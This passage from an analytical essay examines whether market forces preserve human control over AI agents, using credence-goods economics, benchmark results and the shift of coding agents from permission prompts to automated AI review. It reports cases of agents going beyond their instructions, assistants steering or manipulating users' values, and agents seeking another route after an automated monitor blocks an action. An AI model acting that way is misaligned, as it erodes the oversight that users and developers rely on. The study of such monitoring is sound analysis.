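The mechanisms so far could keep a company from removing human control, and some people hope that a company can also raise the standard for its rivals. Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that one developer's safety policies would encourage others to adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic as the first company to publish such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. That policy concerns catastrophic risks from powerful models, but a good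 design for human approval could spread the same way if customers liked it and rivals copied it to keep up.

*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts part of this argument. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, which pushes its developer to fix the problem. Once one developer finds a fix, its rivals have to find one quickly too. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risks because one careless developer could harm everyone. It matters less for a feature that mainly protects its user, such as approval steps, since a wholesaler that wants them needs only one good seller to offer them.

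According to Askell and colleagues, rivals can maintain a shared standard more easily if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone complies and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company that breaks the standard gains little by doing so, and if those that comply lose little as a result.

Anthropic's safety policy shows that a company may loosen a commitment when keeping it alone would put it at a disadvantage. The original version required Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely control. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, under which it will no longer delay development if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). Anthropic said that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness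 and economic growth. GovAI hopes that rivals will copy the new version's public risk reports, but worries that they will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, says Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This warning makes the change less surprising, but it also means the original promise depended partly on competitors.

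This is evidence against relying on a race to the top for costly restraint. It is much weaker evidence about permission prompts, because a company that adds a prompt and loses customers can remove it in the next update. If the race-to-the-top argument holds for human-control features, we would expect companies to copy their rivals' successful features before any law requires it, and to advertise them.

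### Acting before the harm

One objection is that demand, liability and reputation act too late. Buyers change software after a loss, victims sue after an injury, and a company's reputation suffers after a scandal.

The threat of losing customers or being sued can change what companies do before either happens. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller with enough future profit at stake never cheats, so no customer ever has to leave. Shavell similarly argues that if the negligence rule works perfectly, companies take the required care and courts never find anyone negligent. A lack of lawsuits against AI companies could therefore mean either that liability is working or that nobody fears it. Companies' behavior before anyone sues them, including the terms of their contracts and the insurance they buy, is more informative.

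Insurers can react before anyone is harmed. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm* describes how swine flu vaccine makers could not get liability insurance because insurers feared lawsuits over inadequate warnings. Such early pressure can threaten useful products as well as carelessly made ones.

Buyers can also learn about risks before suffering losses themselves. They can run trials, read about other customers' problems and consult benchmarks, although Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to worry that developers will game the benchmarks. A finance manager who hears that a competitor's agent paid a fraudster can ask for an approval step the same week.

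This reply works best for harms that are common enough to predict and small enough to survive. Invoice agents that miscode entries, for example, will produce a record of errors within months. Companies, buyers and insurers may all misjudge a new type of failure because it has no record. Askell and colleagues consider a "wait and see" approach especially dangerous when failures could be irreversible or catastrophic. They think that if AI progress came in sudden jumps, lawsuits and market responses might do little to encourage safety, and industry self-regulation or international oversight could work better.

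Governments can also require a company to have the means to cover a large loss before it happens. Shavell (2005), in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, examines rules that require people to hold enough assets or liability insurance before they engage in a risky activity, as some laws do for driving and handling hazardous waste. Under such a rule, a start-up with $2 million in assets would have to insure its agent against the $20 million loss. If the insurer could tell whether the agent stopped to ask before making large payments, the start-up would pay a higher premium from the day it removed that step.

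## The case that the outcome depends on whether buyers can verify control

A third view of competition holds that whether human control survives depends on whether buyers can tell control that works from an imitation. Customers want protection against mistakes, but when they choose an agent they see only a prompt, an explanation or a log, and a seller can supply all of these without the protection. Insurers have the same difficulty, because they can charge more for an agent that skips approval only if they can find out how it behaves.

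### Goods that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, a search good that shoppers can inspect before they pay, and wine, an experience good that they have to try. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge reliably even after using them. Car repair is a standard example. If a mechanic replaces the engine and the car runs, the owner still does not know whether an oil change would have been enough.

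Most human-control features combine all three kinds of quality:

| Feature | Visible before purchase | Learned through use | Hard to judge even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | That it appears | How much time it takes | Whether it catches errors that would otherwise get through |
| Explanation | That the product gives one | Whether it is easy to follow | Whether it reflects how the system reached its decision |
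| List of options | That the user makes the choice | Whether the results are satisfactory | Whether the list steered the choice |
| Audit trail | What it claims to record | Whether it is easy to search | Whether it leaves anything out |

The drawbacks of control mostly appear in the first two columns and the benefits in the last, so an imitation of control may do better in a trial than real control. A prompt that shows only a supplier's name and an "approve" button takes three seconds to answer, while one that shows the purchase order and the supplier's previous bank account might take thirty.

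According to Nelson's *Advertising as Information*, advertising gives buyers direct information about search qualities. A manager can learn from an advertisement that an agent asks for approval before it pays, and can confirm this in a demonstration, but neither can confirm that asking prevents fraud.

### A market for imitations

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of each item and buyers know only the average. In his example, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer would value it at 1.5*x*, so both could gain from every sale. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price, *p*. Owners offer only the cars that they value at *p* or less, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. To a buyer, the average car on offer is therefore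 worth

1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody buys.

Human control could disappear from a market in a similar way. Suppose real control is worth $30 a month to a customer and costs $15 to supply, because the seller keeps testing that its agent stops when it should. An imitation shows the same prompts but costs $2 to supply and is worth nothing to the customer. Customers cannot tell the two apart, but they know the share *s* of products that are real, so they pay $30 × *s* for either.

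profit from real control = 30*s* − 15

profit from an imitation = 30*s* − 2

| Share that is real | Price | Profit from real control | Profit from an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $27 | $12 | $25 |
| 70% | $21 | $6 | $19 |
| 50% | $15 | $0 | $13 |
| 30% | $9 | −$6 | $7 |
| 5% | $1.50 | −$13.50 | −$0.50 |

Imitators earn $13 more than real suppliers whatever share of products is real, so real suppliers have a reason to become imitators even while their own product is profitable. Once that share falls below one half, real suppliers lose money and leave, and customers who would pay $30 for a product that costs $15 to supply can no longer buy it. Price competition makes this worse, because if rivals push the price below $15, real suppliers lose money even when almost every product is real.

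A seller can become an imitator just by no longer testing its approval step. Akerlof explains that when buyers judge quality by the market average, the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it.

The example assumes that customers know how many products are real. With a credence good, they may not know this and may keep buying imitations. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes an insect repellent that is too weak to work. Customers who believe in it keep buying it, and sellers compete until the fraud earns them no profit. Similarly, competition could push the price of imitation control down to $2 while customers kept paying for approval steps that do nothing. A market full of prompts and logs might therefore offer very little protection, and a count of documented features, such as the one by Staufer and colleagues,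 would not reveal the problem.

On this explanation, buyers want control and would pay for it if they could verify it. If that is right, control features should hold up better when their failures show quickly, and good public tests should bring back features that had decayed. Better information would not change the result if competition removed control only because human control is slow.

### When credence markets work

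Credence markets can work, since people do get their cars repaired. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) analyze when such markets work. In their model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. An expert diagnoses the problem and provides either a cheap treatment, which fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes either.

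The expert can cheat in three ways. For an invoice agent, undertreatment means skipping a thorough check that an invoice needed, overtreatment means making a check the invoice did not need, and overcharging means billing for a check it never made.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market prevents all three at no extra cost if customers are alike, each customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis, and there is liability, verifiability, or both. Liability means that the expert cannot provide a treatment that is too weak. Verifiability means that the customer can see and prove which treatment the expert provided.

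Suppose routine processing of an invoice costs a seller 10 cents, a thorough check costs $1.10, and one invoice in ten needs the check. If customers can verify the work, the seller can charge the same markup on both services, for example by pricing them at 12 cents and $1.12. It then earns two cents either way and has no reason to choose the wrong service, which customers can infer from the price list. The seller would have an incentive to check every invoice if the markup were bigger on thorough checks, or to check none if it were bigger on routine processing.

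If only liability holds, competing sellers charge a single price of 20 cents, the average cost. Exaggerating the work would not raise that price, and liability stops them from skipping necessary checks.

If neither condition holds, sellers process every invoice routinely, whatever they claim to do. Customers who understand this pay only what unchecked processing is worth to them, and some stop buying. A seller is in this position if it charges a flat monthly subscription, accepts no responsibility for losses and provides no reliable log, since every thorough check then reduces its profit.

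The condition that customers stay with one seller matters when sellers are liable but customers cannot verify the work. At a flat price of 20 cents, easy invoices subsidise difficult ones. A rival can offer to process the easy ones for 10 cents and send the rest back. The flat-price sellers then receive only difficult invoices and have to charge $1.10, and some customers pay for two diagnoses. In the model, this can happen when a diagnosis costs less than the difference in cost between difficult and easy invoices multiplied by the share that are easy, which here is $1.00 × 0.9, or 90 cents. Software can probably inspect an invoice for less than that, so AI companies should not count on customers to stay. The problem disappears if customers can verify the work, because the price for each type of invoice can then stay close to its cost.

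These results apply better to some human-control features than to others. In the model, customers eventually notice undertreatment because the car does not start. Dulleck and colleagues distinguish this from goods such as dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it. A fraudulent payment is like the broken car, because somebody will eventually notice the missing money. Steering by advice is more like the tuna. A manager who picks a supplier from an assistant's list of three may be satisfied and never hear of a better fourth, and if nobody notices the harm, neither liability nor customer complaints can correct it.

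Dulleck and colleagues also tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers set prices for high and low quality, customers decided whether to trade, and sellers then chose what to provide and what to charge. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Theory predicted that liability or verifiability alone would be enough. In the experiment, liability was crucial, but verifiability had at most a minor effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference.

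Reputation did better in an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues use as a comparison. Customers in that experiment could observe quality after buying, and both reputation and competition improved the outcome. A game with two quality levels leaves out much of what happens in a software market, but these results suggest that an audit trail will help less than the theory predicts unless somebody also has to pay when control fails. They also suggest that reputation protects customers mainly from failures they can notice.

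### Certificates and warranties

Certification could let customers pay for real control without inspecting it themselves. Suppose a certifier rejects a fraction *t* of imitations and wrongly rejects a fraction *e* of real products, and that a rejected product earns nothing. At price *P*, a real supplier expects to earn (1 − *e*)*P* − 15 and an imitator (1 − *t*)*P* − 2. Real control is at least as profitable when

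(*t* − *e*) × *P* ≥ 13

At a price of $30, the certifier has to reject imitations at least 43 percentage points more often than it rejects real control, so an imperfect test can be good enough. If competition lowers the price to $20, the gap has to be at least 65 points.

What the certifier checks matters more than how strictly it checks. If it checks only that an approval prompt appears, imitations pass as often as real products (*t* equals *e*), and the certificate is useless at any price. Akerlof makes a related point about schools, whose certificates help able students only if employers find them credible. Companies that buy software often ask for certificates, so it matters whether certifiers test how well an approval step works or only confirm that it exists.

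A warranty makes the seller bear the risk that its approval step fails. Suppose the seller pays the customer an amount *W* whenever the step provably fails, which happens in 5% of months with imitation control and 1% of months with real control. The imitator's expected monthly payments are higher by 0.04 × *W*, which cancels its $13 advantage when *W* is $325. At that level, a supplier of real control charging $30 would still earn $11.75 a month. If failures were ten times rarer for both, the warranty would have to pay $3,250 to cancel the same advantage.

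Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss the drawbacks of warranties on car repairs. A bad repair may hold for months, so a useful warranty has to last a long time, but the car may meanwhile break down for unrelated reasons. An owner who is fully compensated also has less reason to look after the car. Similarly, a wholesaler whose software company refunds every fraudulent payment has less reason to make its clerk read the drafts. The warranty could improve the agent's warnings but weaken the human review they support.

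### Published tests of support for human agency

Public tests can reveal failures that most customers would never see. If an approval step fails on average once every twenty years for each customer, a product with 2,000 customers will have about 100 failures a year. Testers can look for such failures before anyone loses money, as crash testers do with cars.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, developed a test of this kind for chat assistants. They define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action, and they measure six behaviours that they think support it. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 wrote and screened simulated user requests, from which the researchers kept a varied set of 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the replies, starting at ten points and deducting for specified faults. The average scores of 25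 models were low to moderate:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
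| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |

On important decisions, the typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway, which comes close to imitation control. Some users would prefer such a reply, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may also want an immediate answer instead of a clarifying question.

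Anthropic's models averaged 60% on deferring important decisions, compared with 26% for OpenAI's models and 18% for xAI's Grok models. Anthropic's models also supported agency most overall, but they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. A buyer who relied on the overall ranking would therefore choose the developer whose assistants were most likely to steer users away from an unusual preference.

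Scores also changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models the earlier way, but their data cannot show whether customers' preferences were among those incentives. Scores for asking clarifying questions rose, however. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%, which is evidence against a steady decline in every human-control feature.

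Even an accurate score for a model may not carry over to a product built on it. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, including a word limit. Companies routinely add their own instructions when they build products on a model.

People also disagree about what good support looks like. In a separate study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 replies using materials similar to those given to the AI marker. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the disagreement may be about what agency means, and some may come from haste. Either way, if people disagree this much when asked to look for specific faults, ordinary users are unlikely to notice those faults reliably while doing something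 else.

Sturgeon and colleagues call their benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage its use as a leaderboard or a target. It covers single replies from chat assistants, not agents that make payments, and the newest models tested date from summer 2025. The study did not examine whether buyers choose products by these scores. A buyer could still use the results to ask a developer why a behaviour changed between versions.

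### Customers that run their own tests

Large customers can run their own tests instead of waiting for public ones. Before buying an invoice agent, a retailer can plant 300 invoices with changed bank details and count how often the agent stops. If it stops every time, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent misses no more than about one in 100. The retailer can also plant errors in its clerks' queues to find out whether the clerks read the drafts. It then learns before buying what another customer might not learn in years of use. Sellers that want the contract therefore have a reason to build controls that work.

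Smaller customers are unlikely to do the testing themselves, but they also benefit from it if the seller gives everyone the same product. If each planted invoice takes $10 of staff time to prepare, 300 of them cost $3,000. That is little compared with a contract worth $500,000 a year, but more than a year's subscription for a wholesaler paying $200 a month.

However, Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a seller with market power may give some customers a careful diagnosis and others a cheaper, less suitable service. They point to computer makers that sell both through specialist dealers, who give advice, and through warehouses, which do not. An AI company could similarly include well-tested approval steps in its business edition and weaker ones in its cheap edition. Expertise can protect the people who have it without protecting anyone else. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in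 which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

Test results also go out of date. A retailer that tested an assistant built on Claude 3.5 would have learned little about how Claude 4 maintains social boundaries. The retailer would have to test again after each update, which it could do only if the seller announced updates or let customers stay on an older version.

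Companies will also test mainly for failures that cost them money. A retailer has good reason to look for missed fraud, but less reason to check whether an assistant steers its staff or harms other people.

Explanations are harder to test, because the retailer does not know how the agent reached its decision. The retailer can change one detail of an invoice, such as the supplier's country, and see whether the decision changes without the explanation mentioning that detail. This can expose a misleading explanation, but an agent that passes may still omit the influence of details that nobody thought to change.

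## What human review costs and when it pays

A retailer that finds an approval step that works still has to decide whether it is worth its clerks' time. Hand's rule for the barge owner gives most of the answer, but a human check needs one more term, because a reviewer may look straight at a harmful action and approve it. Checking an action pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, *L* is the loss this avoids, and *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

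Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and automated review caught 89%. Take the testers' rate for *d*, and assume that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that each review costs $0.50 of a developer's time. If a harmful action would cost $5,000, a review saves about $0.07 on average, so the company loses $0.43 every time the agent asks. If it would cost $1 million, a review saves $13.60. The check breaks even at a loss of about $37,000, but that figure moves a lot with the assumptions:

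| Assumption | Loss at which a human check breaks even |
|---|---|
| As above | $37,000 |
| The reviewer catches half of harmful actions | $10,000 |
| Harmful actions are ten times rarer | $368,000 |
| A review costs $5 | $368,000 |
| Automated review first stops 89% of harmful actions | $334,000 |

The last row assumes that the person still catches 13.6% of what automated review misses, which may be too high if the person and the automated review miss the same things. Even at that rate, a company with automated review would have little reason to ask a person about anything but the most dangerous actions.

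A review can be worth less to the buyer than to society. If 97% of the $1 million loss falls on outsiders, the buyer counts only its own $30,000 and values the review at about $0.41. It then drops a $0.50 review that prevents an average of $13.60 in losses. Slightly more liability would change this decision, since the buyer would keep the review if it expected to bear 3.7% of the loss instead of 3%. If the total loss were $100,000, the buyer would have to bear 37%.

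Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If a reviewer wrongly refuses one good action in 100 and each refusal wastes $20 of work, false alarms cost about $0.20 per action. That is more than the $0.07 the review saves for the $5,000 loss, so review would leave the company worse off even if the reviewer worked for free.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar rule for whole tasks. A task is worth verifying only while human verification costs less than a "verification budget", the most anyone would pay for safety. Under a separate condition, a task is automated when an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. As agents get cheaper, more tasks meet this second condition, but they don't become any easier to verify. The amount of unchecked work can therefore grow even if review costs no more than before.

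### Whether reviewers improve the result

The 13.6% figure comes from one experiment on one kind of mistake. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

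In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The person and AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both outcomes. The participants used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task:

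| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that how well people judge when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task itself. If so, human review should get worse relative to the AI working alone as models improve, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for decisions with checkable answers, unless the collaboration is deliberately designed to use what the person adds. It also notes that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly used simpler classifiers.

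A newer analysis found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined only generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

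That is a bigger gap than 0.23, but it is weak evidence that the penalty has grown. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.18 to 0.52 in the new analysis and from 0.07 to 0.39 in the old one, so chance could easily explain the difference. The two analyses also cover different tasks and systems. AI agents found and read the papers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

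How people and AI share the work may matter more. In the new analysis, pairs did better when they divided the task than when they did not. The comparison is exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the earlier example of the clerk who checks only invoices with new bank details and leaves routine coding to the agent.

People can also improve on a strong AI system when they make the final decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional stock-planning algorithm fed its output to a language model, and a person then made the decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the algorithm with a person and the algorithm with a language model. This is one experiment with three versions of the task, but it shows that the average penalty does not apply in every case.

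These studies mostly measure average performance on ordinary cases, but much of the purpose of approval steps is to catch rare, serious failures. Some experiments in the 2024 analysis scored people on as few as 15 images, others on as many as 500. A failure that happens once in 10,000 actions would almost never appear in tests of that size. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could therefore still save more money than she costs by stopping one ruinous payment.

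### The queue for review

Software provides the best evidence on speed, because developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes enter the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

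Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a written comment. Reviews with comments fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed near 50%. The company still did more human review than it had before AI, but its output grew faster than its capacity to review it. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, and because the total was 3.1 times as large, they reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many.

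Changes labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging than changes of similar size without that label by the same developer in the same month. The company eventually approved some changes automatically, without human review, which kept its measured delays down.

It is less clear what the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that developers merged stayed about the same. The skipped reviews may have caught very little, AI reviewers may have caught the same problems, or the damage may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues find no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. Their study covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and its developers chose when to start using AI.

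*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes similar pressure elsewhere and a dispute over how to respond. It reports that some developers see human review as the obstacle to faster work, while others want a person to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first side and told its agents that people must not review code.

How much a company gains by skipping review depends on what else limits its output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of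 code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human or AI effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for effort at later stages. If AI multiplies the supply of code by *A* and nothing else changes, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

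1 ÷ ∛(*θ*/*A*³ + 1 − *θ*)

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both the code and the effort available at the next stage would double output. Once code is cheap, a company therefore gains far more from speeding up or removing human work than from buying a better code generator.

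This supports the case that competition puts pressure on human review, but the human work in the model includes much more than approval, such as testing a product, polishing it and finding out whether anyone wants it. The extra output may also be worth little. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises managers to look for places where AI can reduce the red tape around approvals.

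Anthropic has more direct data on how permission prompts affect output. Among business customers who have adopted Claude Code, those using auto mode, which replaces most prompts with automated review, produce about 25% more pull requests. But customers chose their own settings, and developers who already produce a lot, or who work on low-risk projects, may be more likely to turn the prompts off. Even if the prompts caused the whole difference, the effect on finished products would probably be smaller. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the agents that raised pull requests by 65% raised releases by 20%. At that ratio, 25% more pull requests would mean about 8% more releases.

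### An economy of tools or agents

A few percent of output matters to one software company, but some economists expect much larger gains from AI that works without people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate the difference by simulating the years 2025 to 2045 in two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, while in Agent World it can replace them and increase its own numbers.

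| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |

On average across 1,000 simulations, the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average a lot. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.7, which is a better guide to a typical run.

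Most of the gap comes from how Sytsma defines the scenarios. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World, and Agent World removes that limit. Agent World also assumes that AI is safe, that the transition is smooth, and that each agent does the work of one to ten people. Sytsma therefore calls the faster growth unsurprising. Tool World still outperforms Agent World in about 2% of simulations, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

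The simulation is weak evidence about permission prompts, because an economy could have billions of agents that ask a person only before irreversible actions. In the simulation, growth improves only slightly when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, while economies where they make up at least 90% eventually grow more than 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World. If that is right, countries and companies may feel little pressure to give up human control at first and much more pressure later.

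Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for its slower growth until 2045. For a catastrophe that would cost 20 years of GDP, a simple expected-value calculation would favour Tool World if it made the catastrophe 6 to 14 percentage points less likely. A wholesaler buying invoice software would not pay extra for that benefit, so this is the problem of the outside loss again, on a much larger scale.

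### Where the penalty is growing

Review time has grown most clearly in software development, where AI has made it easy to produce work that a person still needs minutes or hours to understand. The same should happen in other work if agents can produce a lot of it quickly, software can check most of it, and people can undo mistakes. Routine invoice coding meets these conditions, but a wholesaler's payments mostly do not, because the wholesaler has a limited number of bills to pay, however fast its agent works.

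The loss in quality from human review should grow on decisions with checkable answers as AI overtakes the people reviewing it, although the two meta-analyses do not yet show the average effect getting worse. There is less reason to expect this on creative work, where the 2024 analysis found that human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. In the newer analysis, people and AI working alone did about equally well on creative tasks. Human review should also remain useful when the reviewer has information the AI lacks, such as whether the goods arrived.

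The penalty for requiring human review of rare, expensive actions need not grow as models improve, because customers may trust better models with larger payments and more important systems. If harmful actions become ten times rarer but the average loss from each becomes ten times larger, review prevents as much loss on average as before. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode as the default.

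## What happened to approval steps in coding agents

Coding agents offer the most direct test so far of whether approval steps survive competition, because their developers can count how many users turn off permission prompts. In 2026, rivals Anthropic and OpenAI both built automated review to replace the prompts.

### What users did with the prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file edit and command. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

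Anthropic thinks the rise reflects growing trust and users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves. Some of it may also reflect which users reached high session counts. The study counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked the prompts from the start.

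People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic takes these interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often. The approval figure counts sessions and the interruption figure counts turns, so comparing them cannot show whether the extra interruptions make up for the lost approvals.

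Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that. Users seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work, so interrupting probably doesn't replace a check on rare, harmful commands.

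By the summer, many users had turned off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions, many broad enough to allow almost anything. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

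OpenAI saw the same behaviour in its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe users who gave the agent full access, wrote overly broad permissions, or approved commands they did not understand. They argue that frequent prompts had made the product less secure, because frustrated users removed protections they would have kept if the product had prompted them less often.

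### From prompts to automated review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode, some actions need no review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where the user can easily undo the change. A second AI model checks all other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders what was flagged. If the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

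The change from an optional preview to a default took less than five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic releases auto mode as a preview on its Team plan |
| April | OpenAI releases a similar option, Auto-review, for Codex |
| 10 July | Anthropic makes auto mode generally available in Claude Code |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
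| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most Claude apps on those plans |

Anthropic has since gone further. According to the Claude Code documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations with a special configuration for health data.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode also changed. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the March announcement, presented it as a middle path for people who would otherwise skip permission checks. Anthropic's engineers tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions, but Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of the real cases. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The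 engineers wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. In August, Anthropic made it the default for careful and careless users alike, saying that it now matched or beat the average person at reviewing requests.

OpenAI reduced prompts in a different way. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs permission only to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

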